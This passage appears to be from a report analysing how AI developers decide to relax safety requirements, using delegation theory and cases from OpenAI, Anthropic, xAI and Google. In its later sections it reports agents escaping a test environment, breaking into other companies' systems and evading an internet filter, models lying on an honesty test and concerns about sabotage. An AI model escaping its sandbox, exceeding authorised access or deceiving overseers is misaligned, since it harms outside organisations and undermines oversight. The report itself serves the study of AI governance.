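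But taking the decision away from developers could leave everyone knowing less. Ball and Gao studied a case in which the informed party must first make an effort to learn the facts, and the principal cannot observe that effort. Someone with little say over the decision has little reason to make it. When the bias is small, their remedy is a cap together with a ban on the compromise that the informed party would choose if it had not learned the facts. For A that compromise is about 0.45%, so a developer who had skipped the research would have to settle for something it liked less. They also found conditions under which a slightly biased decider is better for the principal than an unbiased one, because the ban then does the principal less harm. This is an argument against removing developers from the decision entirely, though it is weaker where a regulator can require the tests and check that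 the company ran them.

### A cap for requirement A

At *b* = 0.2, the cap of 0.8 corresponds to a limit of 0.5%. The rule could read, "The developer may raise the limit in A to any figure up to 0.5%." The outsider must set the cap before the developer knows its test results. The outsider must also specify the test, because otherwise the developer could stay under 0.5% by discarding prompts.

A company that wanted a limit above 0.5% would probably ask for an exception. An outsider with no new evidence should refuse, because the request shows only that the best limit is between 0.4% and 0.6%, and 0.5% is already the best guess for that range. Exceptions make sense only if whoever grants them can examine the evidence.

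The outsider could instead let the developer propose any limit, but keep the right to veto it. Dessein found that a veto usually leaves the principal worse off than full delegation, unless the conflict of interest is extreme. Marino (2007) replied in *Delegation versus Veto in Organizational Games of Strategic Communication* that this result does not hold in another reasonable model. It is therefore not settled whether a cap is better than a veto, though a cap has the practical advantage that nobody has to review each proposal.

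Paperwork could supplement the cap. Ambrus and Egorov (2009), in *Delegation and Nonmonetary Incentives*, showed that the best rule can attach burdensome procedures to certain choices even if the procedures are pure waste. A developer that had to write a long justification for any limit above 0.3% would choose one only when it gained enough to make the work worthwhile. The justification would also be useful to an assessor.

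The developer can decide alone whether to relax D, because most of the harm would fall on the developer itself, giving it little reason to keep user data for too long. Relaxing C mostly harms others, which suggests setting a minimum period for keeping transcripts that the developer may not shorten.

### When the assumptions fail

The cap of 1 − *b* depends on every value of *x* being equally likely. Alonso and Matouschek (2008), in *Optimal delegation*, gave conditions under which the best rule is an unbroken range of permitted choices, and showed that these hold when the two parties' preferences are sufficiently aligned. *Optimal Defaults, Limited Enforcement and the Regulation of Contracts* (2022) sets out one version of their test and applies it to a regulator. This version multiplies the probability that the best choice is at or below some value by the gap between what the informed party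 wants at that value and the average best choice up to it. If the product curves upwards as the value rises, a single range (or a single choice) is best. In the model for A, the product is *x*²/2 + *bx*, which curves upwards.

*Random Cap* (Jia, 2026) shows how a cap can fail. In terms of requirement A, suppose the best limit is either 0.3% or 0.55%, with equal probability, and the developer wants a limit 0.05 percentage points above the best one in each case. If a rule permits only those two limits, the developer always chooses the right one, because the wrong one is further from what it wants. No cap achieves this. The same would apply if the classifier's shortfall had two known possible causes, each with its own remedy.

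An outsider may have no idea how likely each value is. For this situation, He, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for the rule with the smallest worst-case loss in *Delegation without Priors*. For biases up to 0.5, no fixed rule can guarantee a loss below *b*². Full freedom and the cap of 1 − *b* both keep the loss to at most *b*², so they are equally good by this standard. Choosing the permitted range partly at random can improve the guarantee, but at *b* = 0.2 it lowers the worst-case loss only from 0.040 to 0.039, which is hardly enough to justify randomizing safety limits.

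The outsider also has to estimate *b*, which is difficult because it can see what the developer chose but not what would have been best. Small errors matter little. If the true bias is 0.2, for example, any cap between 0.45% and 0.55% keeps the loss below 0.032. But if the outsider badly underestimates the bias and it is really 0.4, the loss under the 0.5% cap is 0.088, slightly more than if the outsider decided with no evidence. Competition can increase a developer's bias, so a cap that worked last year may be too loose after a rival's launch.

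Real decisions often involve several requirements at once. *Optimal Delegation in a Multidimensional World* (2022) examines two decisions made together. When the bias on each is at least half the range, separate caps leave the developer no freedom, so both relaxations stay at 0.5. A shared budget, under which the two may add up to at most 1, works better. The developer has to give up some of one relaxation to get more of the other, so its choice shows which one matters more. In the uniform model, this cuts the combined loss from 1/6 to 1/12. A budget covering A and C would let the developer help more defenders if it also monitored more closely. Someone would first have to put the two relaxations on a common scale.

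Squared loss also treats a limit that is too high as no worse than one that is too low by the same amount, which is implausible if a high limit could contribute to a catastrophe. Suppose that above 0.35%, the middle of the scale, any excess over the best limit counts four times. At *b* = 0.2, the developer with full freedom now loses 0.124, more than the ignorant outsider's 0.083. The best cap drops from 0.5% to 0.35%, and the capped developer loses 0.056. If the excess counts 100 times, the loss from full freedom rises to 2.8, but the loss under the cap stays at 0.056 because the developer can't set a limit above 0.35%. The same cap should bind an independent decider, who could also misjudge the evidence and set the limit too high.

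An independent decider may also be biased. An official who fears blame for attacks might set the limit 0.1 lower than the evidence supports, which adds 0.01 to the loss. To beat the capped developer at *b* = 0.2, the official's typical error would have to be below 0.14, compared with 0.17 for an unbiased official. If the official's bias exceeded 0.17, the official would do worse than the developer even with perfect knowledge. The official would also learn less from the developer, because their preferences would be 0.3 apart, too far for unverifiable advice to convey anything in a single message.

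## Who holds the decision inside AI companies

A limit on how far a developer may relax a requirement works only if someone can hold the company's leaders to it. At OpenAI, the chief executive makes the final decision and a board can reverse it. Anthropic also has an outside trust, which must approve some decisions. Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI are less clear publicly about who decides.

### OpenAI's advisers and leadership

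OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers models that could contribute to the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or to hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model with "High" capability in an area such as cybersecurity needs adequate safeguards before release, and one with "Critical" capability also needs them during development.

Suppose the coding agent has High capability, its developer follows OpenAI's procedure, and the launch team wants to raise the limit in A from 0.1% to 0.5%. Staff report on what the model can do and how well the safeguards work. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from different parts of the company, reads the reports and judges whether the safeguards reduce the risk enough. It can recommend release, ask for more tests, or propose stronger safeguards.

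The group sends its recommendation to "OpenAI Leadership", meaning the chief executive or someone he designates. Leadership makes all final decisions, including whether to accept the remaining risk. It can also decide without the group, which cannot "filibuster". Leadership appoints the group's members and chair. Members serve renewable one-year terms, so a member who wants another term depends on the person whose plans they may have to oppose.

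The group decides some matters itself. It approves the accounts of how a model could cause severe harm, and it decides whether the framework covers a model when this is unclear. A narrow reading in either decision could relax a requirement. For changes to the framework, the group recommends and leadership decides, as usual. The chief executive can therefore accept a risk under the existing rules or change them.

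The framework's section on decision-making does not mention shares or bonuses. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told the US Senate in 2023 that he had no equity in the company. Even if that is still true, he may lean towards the company's interests, as the agents in Moore and colleagues' experiments leaned towards the interests of their clients.

OpenAI's board now receives the advisory group's recommendations less directly than it did under the first version of the framework. In 2023, The Edge Singapore reported that the group would send them to both Altman and the board, but under the 2025 version they go to leadership. The board's Safety and Security Committee has "visibility into processes" and can ask for reports and review decisions, which the board can reverse. But directors can only question decisions they know about, and the FAA had a similar problem with MCAS.

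### OpenAI's adjustment clause

The 2025 framework lets OpenAI lower the safeguards it requires if another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable ones. OpenAI must meet four conditions:

- It rigorously confirms that the rival has released such a system.
- It judges that lowering its own safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It publicly acknowledges the change.
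- It keeps its safeguards more protective than the rival's and shares information to support that claim.

Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would now consider releasing even a critical-risk model if a rival had already released a similar one. That is a fair warning about the clause's scope, but the clause would still require OpenAI to have stronger safeguards than the rival.

Outsiders can see whether OpenAI has acknowledged a change, and they can check the comparison with the rival if they have enough information. The judgement about overall risk is harder to check. Suppose a rival's agent complies with 2% of harmful cyber requests. The coding agent's developer could argue that raising its own limit to 1.9% would do little extra harm because attackers will use the rival's agent. The argument has some merit, but it assumes that the two agents are equally useful to attackers, and the developer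 benefits from that assumption.

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, warn that standards could weaken across the industry if companies measure risk against their competitors. OpenAI's fourth condition gives some protection. Two companies with the same clause could not keep lowering their standards in turn, because each would have to stay stricter than the other. A careless company without such a clause could still lead the rest to lower their standards almost to its own level.

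A rival's release can also affect OpenAI's ordinary reviews, because the advisory group considers the baseline risk from other companies' models when it judges whether safeguards are sufficient. The four conditions do not apply to that judgement, although OpenAI promises to publish its reasoning for major releases.

### OpenAI's changes in 2026

OpenAI reorganised the staff who assess its models in the summer of 2026, and accounts of the change differ. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, relayed a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team at the end of July. OpenAI replied, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," but the Financial Times did not withdraw its report. OpenAI said its research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of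 safety.

Both sides agree that senior staff in existing teams now handle the different risks. Their independence depends on whether those teams also build the safeguards. If the person who assesses the coding agent's classifier helped to design it, she would not meet even the lowest level of independence in IEC 61508, that of an "independent person". Reporting to a head of safety would give her some distance from the executives who run products, but she would still be assessing her own work.

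On 18 August OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the framework. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company said the document, most of which dated from December 2023, no longer fitted the systems it was building. OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level, but its *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, placed its model Astra at that level under the existing framework. According to OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, the company was still working on a framework for its new training practices on 28 September. The rewrite does not appear to have come out by late November.

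On 18 November, OpenAI published *Managing frontier AI risk*, a description of its current practice. A model goes through three stages, which are research, use by employees and release to the public, and it must pass a safety review before moving to the next stage. The Safety and Security Committee oversees the determinations made during this process, and the Safety Advisory Group may review them. Under the 2025 framework, the group was responsible for reviewing every release the framework covered, though leadership could go ahead without the group.

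The word "may" could spare the group from routine decisions. It could also let staff below it decide when a model leaves its sealed research environment. That step matters because models that employees use can reach the internet, the company's internal messages and its source code.

The group has more power over whether incidents are made public. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report on the post, any employee can propose publishing an incident, and the group settles any disagreement. Leadership still chooses the group's members.

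### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

The committee began in May 2024 with little independence. Fortune (2024) reported that Altman sat on it with the directors Bret Taylor, Adam D'Angelo and Nicole Seligman. At first the committee could only make recommendations to the full board. Altman left it that September, and Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, became its chair.

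The committee gained more power in October 2025, when OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a company with a legal duty to pursue a stated mission as well as profit. The committee belongs to OpenAI's original nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, which appoints the company's directors and can remove them. According to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that opposed the restructuring, the attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained two terms in return for allowing it. The company's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests, in safety and security decisions. The committee can require the company to reduce a risk, and can halt a release.

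The committee has used this authority. Kolter testified in a lawsuit between Elon Musk and Altman that it had twice formally requested a delay to a model, and that its requests for more information had caused other delays. He said nobody had pushed back. He did not say how long the delays were, so they may have had little effect on OpenAI.

The committee is still not fully independent. In September 2026, Kolter was the only Foundation director who did not also sit on the company's board. Two recently appointed directors, David Vélez and Robin Vince, run companies that are significant OpenAI customers. The OpenAI Foundation has since appointed Paul Christiano, a government adviser on AI safety, to its board and to the committee. He attends the company's board meetings as a non-voting observer, so the committee now has a second member who does not govern the business. But the committee's members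 work part-time, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that they had their own staff to help oversee the company.

The Foundation also owns a stake in OpenAI worth nearly $200 billion. Directors cannot take this money for themselves, but a delay that lowered OpenAI's value would leave the Foundation with less to give away. The duty to consider only the mission may not fully remove this conflict of interest, because a director could sincerely believe that the Foundation's grants serve the mission.

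How much the committee controls depends on what counts as a "safety and security" decision, and OpenAI has not published its interpretation. Raising the limit on how much the coding agent may help attackers would surely qualify. Keeping user data for longer than 30 days might count as a privacy matter and never reach the committee.

OpenAI's legal commitments are narrower than its older framework. In May 2026 it published the *Frontier Governance Framework* to comply with Californian and EU law. California can fine developers up to $1 million for each violation of the frameworks they publish under its law. Not For Private Gain points out that OpenAI's new document leaves out the advisory group's responsibility for judging capabilities and safeguards. On that reading, OpenAI could bypass the group without breaking the commitments that California enforces. OpenAI (2026) maintains that the older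 framework remains the foundation and includes practices that go beyond what the law requires.

### Anthropic's officer, board and trust

A Responsible Scaling Officer oversees compliance with Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. Under version 2.2, in force until February 2026, the officer and the chief executive together decided whether a model could go ahead. The board approved changes to the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. In October 2024 Anthropic gave the officer's job to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer, who took over from another co-founder. A co-founder in that job understands the models very well, but has helped to build them and stands to gain from their success.

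Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* how the policy changed in February 2026. Anthropic now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, giving its reasons for continuing to develop and release its models. The board and the Trust must approve the report if those reasons rest partly on marginal risk, meaning the risk Anthropic adds to what other developers already create.

This is stricter about who decides than OpenAI's clause is. OpenAI's leadership can judge for itself that a rival's release justifies weaker safeguards, whereas Anthropic's executives need two other bodies to agree when they rely on such an argument. But the executives do not need this approval if they conclude that a model's risk is low in absolute terms, which gives them a reason to prefer that conclusion. Williams and Freund suggested that Anthropic should also require the board's approval before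 releasing any model above a set level of capability.

Anthropic created the Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023. Its trustees own no Anthropic shares and choose their own successors. Anthropic designed the Trust to elect a growing number of the company's directors, eventually a majority. Shareholders can change the Trust's powers without the trustees' consent, but only by a very large majority. Of the bodies described here, the Trust has the least financial interest in the company's profits, though its influence over day-to-day decisions is mostly indirect.

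That influence grew with version 3.2 of the policy, in April 2026. According to Anthropic (2026), the Trust can now request an outside review of a Risk Report, and Anthropic must get the Trust's approval for its choice of reviewer and brief the Trust regularly. Under version 3.0, outside review was compulsory only if the report covered an extremely capable model and Anthropic had redacted it heavily. The new powers do not let the Trust block a release.

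Version 3.3 followed on 26 May and was still the latest version on Anthropic's list at the start of July. It revised the capability threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons but did not change the Trust's powers.

### Twelve companies' frameworks

Stelling and colleagues at the nonprofit SaferAI compared the frameworks of twelve companies in December 2025. They scored each framework on 65 weighted criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that copied the best practice found on each criterion would have scored 51%.

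The gap was widest in risk governance, which covers who makes decisions and who checks them. The median score was 20%, while a company combining the best practices would have scored 75%. The median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was zero, and only Anthropic documented a similar position. Seven of the twelve scored zero for involving internal audit, the department that checks a company's own procedures.

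These scores measure what companies promise in writing, so a company with good unwritten practices would score badly. They also don't measure how well a promised arrangement works. Anthropic got credit for its officer, but the criterion doesn't assess whether a co-founder is independent enough for the job. The study also predates Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite.

Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI were among the twelve, and none of the three documented an executive risk officer. Most of the frameworks also left it unclear who had the final decision or a veto. Ownership gives some idea of who could overrule whom. Google owns Google DeepMind, so DeepMind's leaders answer to Google's. Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the shareholder votes at Meta, so the board could hardly overrule him for long. Elon Musk has similar control over xAI. A safety adviser who disagreed with Zuckerberg at Meta or Musk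 at xAI would have no more powerful body to appeal to.

A company may name who can approve a model without naming anyone who can withdraw it. Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab's own code* (2026) describes an analysis by researchers at Oxford and SaferAI of public documents from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The researchers found no one named as having the power to pause or restrict a model the company uses internally. One named role could approve temporary use before an audit was complete, but no role was responsible for ending that use. Someone inside each company may well have that job, but an outsider would not know whom to hold responsible if a temporary relaxation became permanent.

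### Grades of independence

The grades in IEC 61508 apply to assessors, but they also help compare the bodies that make or can overrule a decision. The grades below are estimates based on the published arrangements.

| Body | Part in a relaxation | Who appoints it | Closest grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group | Recommends | OpenAI's leadership | Independent person, for members who did not work on the model or its safeguards |
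| OpenAI's leadership | Decides | The company's board | None |
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | Oversees, and can halt a release | The Foundation's board | Independent organisation on paper, nearer a department in practice |
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer | Oversees compliance | Anthropic | None while the officer also leads research |
| Anthropic's board | Approves reports that rely on marginal risk | Shareholders and the Trust | None |
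| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | Approves the same reports, and can request outside review | The trustees | Independent organisation |

OpenAI's committee is the hardest body to grade. The Foundation is legally separate from the company, but most of the Foundation's directors also help govern the company, and the company supplies the resources the Foundation uses to oversee it. Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI are not in the table because the study does not identify their decision-makers clearly enough to grade them.

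A high grade for independence does not imply much power. The Trust is more independent than OpenAI's committee but, unlike the committee, cannot stop a release. For the coding agent, the Trust would be better placed to give an unbiased view of raising the limit in A, but the committee would be better placed to prevent the increase.

### The board crisis of November 2023

A board's formal power may also fail when the board tries to use it. On 17 November 2023 the board of OpenAI's nonprofit dismissed Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. The board had the right to do so, and its members' duty was to the mission rather than to investors. Nearly all of OpenAI's employees then threatened to leave, and Microsoft, its largest investor, offered them jobs. Altman returned as chief executive within five days, and most of the directors who had voted to remove him left the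 board.

OpenAI's directors could dismiss the chief executive, but they could not run the company without its staff. Many employees owned shares whose value would have collapsed with the company, so their threat to resign put the board under the financial pressure that the nonprofit was supposed to resist. A committee that blocked an important release could face the same pressure.

The crisis is imperfect evidence about safety decisions, because the board did not dismiss Altman for releasing a particular model. The board also explained the dismissal poorly. Employees might have accepted a decision if the board had shown them clear test results and identified a specific danger.

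OpenAI's defenders can reply that the structure has changed since then. The committee can now delay one model instead of removing the chief executive, which gives employees much less reason to revolt. Two state attorneys general negotiated the committee's powers and could object if the company ignored them. Kolter testified that the company accepted both of the committee's formal requests, which supports this reply. A harder test would be a long delay to a valuable model that the chief executive wanted to release.

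The committee also has to hear about a problem in time. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Staff had noticed agents communicating across supposedly separate environments as early as May. Not For Private Gain could not determine from public information whether anyone had told the committee.

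## Requirements that AI companies have relaxed or upheld

Critics have accused Anthropic, xAI, OpenAI and Google of relaxing published safety requirements between May 2025 and February 2026. In August and September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI halted some of their work for safety reasons.

In most of the real cases, a safety requirement conflicted with a launch date or with the company's wish to keep up with its rivals, rather than with another safety requirement as in the coding-agent example. A launch date is like another requirement in an infeasible set, and the company could have resolved the conflict by relaxing only the date.

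### Anthropic's rule on insiders

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* includes a set of safeguards called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), with one standard for misuse of a model and another for theft of its weights. Version 2.1, dated 31 March 2025, required strong protection against most would-be thieves, including the company's own employees. A footnote excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders".

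Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, in force from 14 May, excluded many more people. The company now had to guard against insiders only if they were "basic", meaning they had no access to systems that process model weights. Anyone who had that access, or could request it for a limited time, counted as "sophisticated". This definition depends on access, not skill, so it covers an ordinary engineer who works with the weights.

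Eight days later, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company had not established that the model needed these safeguards, but could not rule out that it did. Under the policy, if the company fell short of the security standard, it had to find interim measures that protected the weights equally well, such as an isolated network, or delete the weights. The board approved changes to the policy, which the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer proposed.

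Anthropic argued in a changelog that the weapons risk came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that they were more likely to get one through a universal jailbreak, a method of prompting that reliably defeats the safeguards, than through theft. It also argued that few employees could steal the weights, so excluding them barely changed the risk. It said the main danger from models that could automate AI research was that they would sabotage the company from within, which requires no theft. Anthropic called the revision "minor" on its website.

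In *Ryan Greenblatt's Quick takes* (2025), Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, accused Anthropic of quietly weakening the requirement just before having to meet it. He pointed out that outsiders could not tell how many employees the exclusion covered. The standard still included criminal groups, but they often break in by taking over an employee's account, so a company that cannot stop its own engineers may not stop those groups either. Greenblatt suspected that Anthropic had not met the old requirement, but acknowledged that it might have done so with costly temporary measures. He also thought the immediate danger was small and that other companies had worse security commitments.

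A later account from inside Anthropic partly supports him. Holden Karnofsky, who led the policy's next rewrite, recalled in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that staff had disagreed about what the standard meant. Some thought it required security against technically skilled employees with authorised access to the weights, which he considered unrealistic in the time available. Others had a lower bar in mind, which he thinks the company probably met. The change therefore either removed a requirement Anthropic could not have met by the launch, if the stricter interpretation was right, or mostly clarified the text.

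Anthropic relaxed the requirement by rewriting it, the most visible of the four routes. It published the new wording and its reasons, but did not say whether it had met the old requirement. The company has some interest in strong security, because the model weights are among its most valuable assets, but a thief could do far more harm to others than the company itself would suffer.

At the same launch, Anthropic upheld the standard on misuse. It ran extra classifiers on Opus 4 while still investigating whether the model needed them. The classifiers used more computing power and sometimes blocked harmless requests. Karnofsky believes Anthropic would not have built such strong defences without something like the policy. When staff later considered loosening the classifiers, colleagues often objected that they would have to explain the change in the next public report. Karnofsky was unsure whether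 the defences had been worth the effort.

### xAI's limit on lying

In August 2025 xAI published a fuller version of its safety framework, after a February draft that was largely placeholders. The new version set a limit based on MASK, a test of whether a model lies. Gallagher describes the rule in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* as a ban on deploying any model that lies more than 50% of the time. Gallagher wrote the article for the Midas Project, which campaigns for AI companies to keep such commitments.

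A week later xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9%. The company said the limit did not apply because it had designed the model for coding. This is the second route, in which a company reads a requirement's scope narrowly. Published accounts do not identify who at xAI made the decision.

xAI's position has some merit. People mostly ask a coding model for code, and they can run the code to check it. But Gallagher argues that the risk of losing control of a model is greater when it acts as an agent, as coding models increasingly do. A model that falsely reports that its code passed a test could mislead an engineer who relies on the report. The timing also counts against xAI. With only a week between the framework and the release, the company was probably close to finishing the model when it published the limit, and could have written in an exception for coding models along with its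 reasons.

xAI later released Grok 4.1 Thinking with a score of 49%, just under the limit. The limit may have pushed the company to make the model more honest, or the company may have trained the model to do well on this particular test. Scores on a different honesty test would help to distinguish the two.

### OpenAI's safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex

In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first model it treated as having High capability in cybersecurity. The Midas Project interprets OpenAI's Preparedness Framework as requiring models with that classification to have safeguards against misalignment, meaning a model pursuing goals its developer did not intend.

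Near the beginning of its safety report, OpenAI said it was "activating associated safeguards". On page 29, it acknowledged that these might not appear to meet the framework's standard. OpenAI called the framework's wording ambiguous and said it had meant to require misalignment safeguards only for models that could also work autonomously over long periods. It also said it had no robust way to measure that ability. Gallagher reports that Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, and the writer Zvi Mowshowitz both found the wording clear.

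OpenAI's interpretation plausibly describes what its staff intended, since a model that cannot act alone for long has fewer opportunities to do damage in pursuit of its own goals. But if a safeguard depends on an ability that nobody can measure well, whether it is applied depends on who bears the burden of proof. OpenAI withheld the safeguard because it had not shown that the model had the ability. Anthropic's policy reversed that burden, so Opus 4 received ASL-3 protections before anyone had shown that it needed them.

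This was another narrow reading of scope. OpenAI disclosed the disagreement in its own report, so critics could dispute the reading, but no independent body could settle the dispute before the release.

### Google's tests of Deep Think

On 12 February 2026 Google updated Deep Think, a mode of its Gemini 3 model. The updated mode scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's safety framework calls for new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance".

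The Midas Project asked whether Google had published any safety evaluations of Deep Think. A spokesperson replied that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so that model's evaluations applied. When asked again, Google said it had also run further evaluations and that these confirmed Deep Think was safe to launch. A week later, it released Gemini 3.1 Pro with a separate model card (a document describing a model and its test results). Gallagher infers that Deep Think had been running on the new model all along, which would mean that people used that model for seven days while Google pointed to tests of its predecessor.

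This is the weakest of the five cases. The inference about the underlying model may be correct, but Gallagher does not report that Google confirmed it. A higher score on abstract puzzles also does not show that a model is more dangerous. If Google's further evaluations were adequate, it relaxed at most the timing of publication. Google's first answer is harder to defend, because the framework is worded in terms of performance, and a rise in score from 31.1% to 84.6% looks like a material increase whatever the underlying model. Google could have answered most of the criticism by publishing the further results on the day of the launch.

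### Anthropic's pause commitment

Anthropic's policy used to include a promise, in version 2.2, to "pause training until we have implemented the ASL-3 Security Standard" if a model in training became as capable as one that required ASL-3 security. The company had also made a broader promise not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. It removed the broader promise in version 3.0 on 24 February 2026.

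Anthropic had already widened the escape clause in its old promise. Williams and Freund found that the 2023 version allowed weaker safeguards only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival being about to cause a global catastrophe. From the second version onwards, the clause allowed them if a rival was about to cross one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent safeguards and so posed a serious risk. Anthropic would then have had to acknowledge the danger from AI, including its own models, and press the US government to act.

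The promise conflicted with what Anthropic expected to build. Karnofsky wrote that its leaders saw a reasonable chance that models would cross the next thresholds within two years. Staff generally understood that the company would then have to protect its weights from state-backed attackers. He saw no plausible way to do that in time without pausing, potentially for years, or slowing down almost as much.

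Anthropic gave related reasons in its announcement. It often could not tell from its tests whether a model had crossed a threshold. In biology, its models passed most quick tests. Longer laboratory studies gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models had appeared by the time the studies ended. The company therefore had only a weak case to put to governments, which had turned towards competitiveness and growth. It also thought it might be unable to meet the highest requirements alone.

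Anthropic also argued that if it paused alone, less careful developers would take the lead and it would lose its ability to do safety research. On that view, staying at the frontier is itself a safety requirement, and Anthropic had to relax another one to meet it. Williams and Freund largely accept this argument. But it can justify almost anything that keeps Anthropic competitive, and Anthropic itself judges when it applies.

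### Pressure to find capabilities absent

Karnofsky also wanted the change because he felt "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems to lack relevant capabilities", and similar pressure to declare that safeguards were on track. Declaring that a model had crossed one of the next thresholds could have badly damaged the company by triggering a pause. He did not think this pressure had led Anthropic to make unreasonable decisions.

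His account is valuable because few insiders describe this pressure publicly, but he was not neutral. He disclosed in 2023 that he was married to Anthropic's president and had a financial interest in the company through her. The pressure he described was also an argument for the change he was advocating. His assurance that the decisions were reasonable deserves less weight than his report of the pressure, because the agents in Moore and colleagues' experiments greatly underestimated how much their role had swayed them.

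His argument implies that a strict requirement can make relaxations harder to see. If missing the limit in A forced the coding agent's developer to withdraw the agent for a year, staff who measured 0.13% would have a strong reason to discard a few test prompts. With a milder penalty, they might report the figure honestly, and everyone could debate whether to relax the limit. Openly rewriting the requirement is better than distorting its measurement. But the same argument would count against any serious penalty, including a legal one. The developer could instead keep the penalty and have someone else measure.

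Anthropic was close to one of its thresholds when it made the change. On 10 February 2026 it determined that Claude Opus 4.6 could not fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. It admitted that this was becoming harder to rule out confidently and required more subjective judgements than it would have liked. Crossing the threshold would have obliged Anthropic to explain how it had reduced the risks from a model with misaligned goals. Two weeks later, version 3.0 dropped that obligation and raised the threshold to a model that could compress two years of AI progress into one. The practical loss may have been small, because Anthropic had already chosen to publish a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6.

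Critics focused on trust. In a reply to Karnofsky, one reader said Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company, and called the change a meaningful breach of a promise. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* said Anthropic had abandoned commitments including a promise not to proceed when doing so would be dangerous. Karnofsky accepts that the company was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself, although the policy always allowed revisions.

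Gallagher also objected to the legal arrangements. Shortly before a California law began requiring companies to follow their published frameworks, Anthropic issued a less detailed document to comply with it. The law did not cover the detailed scaling policy, so Anthropic could drop the pause commitment without legal consequences.

Williams and Freund at first criticized the change but came to prefer it to the alternatives, which were for Anthropic to pause and fall behind, or to keep its promise and use the escape clause. They had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and they valued the new public risk reports. They still thought the change made Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks.

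Gizmodo noted that the rewrite appeared during Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over military use of its models, but suggested that the change might have been coming anyway. Karnofsky says he began pushing for it in February 2025, which supports that view.

### Pauses and a shelved release in 2026

Anthropic paused some work six months after dropping the commitment. It reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it had stopped outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and had suspended its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. Training environments are simulated settings in which a model learns by trial and reward. Anthropic had stated in version 3.1 of its policy that it remained free to pause whenever it saw fit. The episode supports Karnofsky's view that a company can pause without having promised to, but suspending some training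 for weeks is a much smaller sacrifice than the years-long pause he feared.

After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it was preparing for release. According to its *Path to Astra*, it also delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August.

A second pause followed in September. Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reported that on 20 September an agent in training had got around an internet filter and consulted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and then paused other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to agents that had probed US government websites during the summer. OpenAI promised to resume training only when it was confident in additional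 safeguards, so the company itself would decide when that condition was met.

In *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), Reuters relayed that OpenAI would not release GPT-6.1 Astra in October as planned, after the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests. OpenAI could have argued that the limits were ambiguous or the tests unrealistic, but it kept the requirement and relaxed the launch date.

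These decisions gave rivals time to catch up, so they are evidence that commercial interest does not always prevail. But they came after OpenAI's agents had attacked another company and Anthropic had disclosed that its own models had broken into three organisations during misconfigured tests. By then, more of any harm the developers caused could come back to them through regulators, customers and the press, so a developer that cared mainly about itself might have made the same choices. Anthropic's precaution with Opus 4 is better evidence of concern for outsiders, because no comparable incident had forced the company to act.

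### The case for revising a requirement late

Lowering a requirement shortly before a launch can be rational. If potential victims of the coding agent improved their defences just before the launch, A could become the right requirement to relax, and the developer would do harm by keeping it merely because the revision came late. The best evidence about a model also comes late, because nobody can test a model before it exists, so even an unbiased company would make some revisions shortly before a launch. Karnofsky adds that if people treat every loosening as dishonourable, companies will be afraid to admit mistakes.

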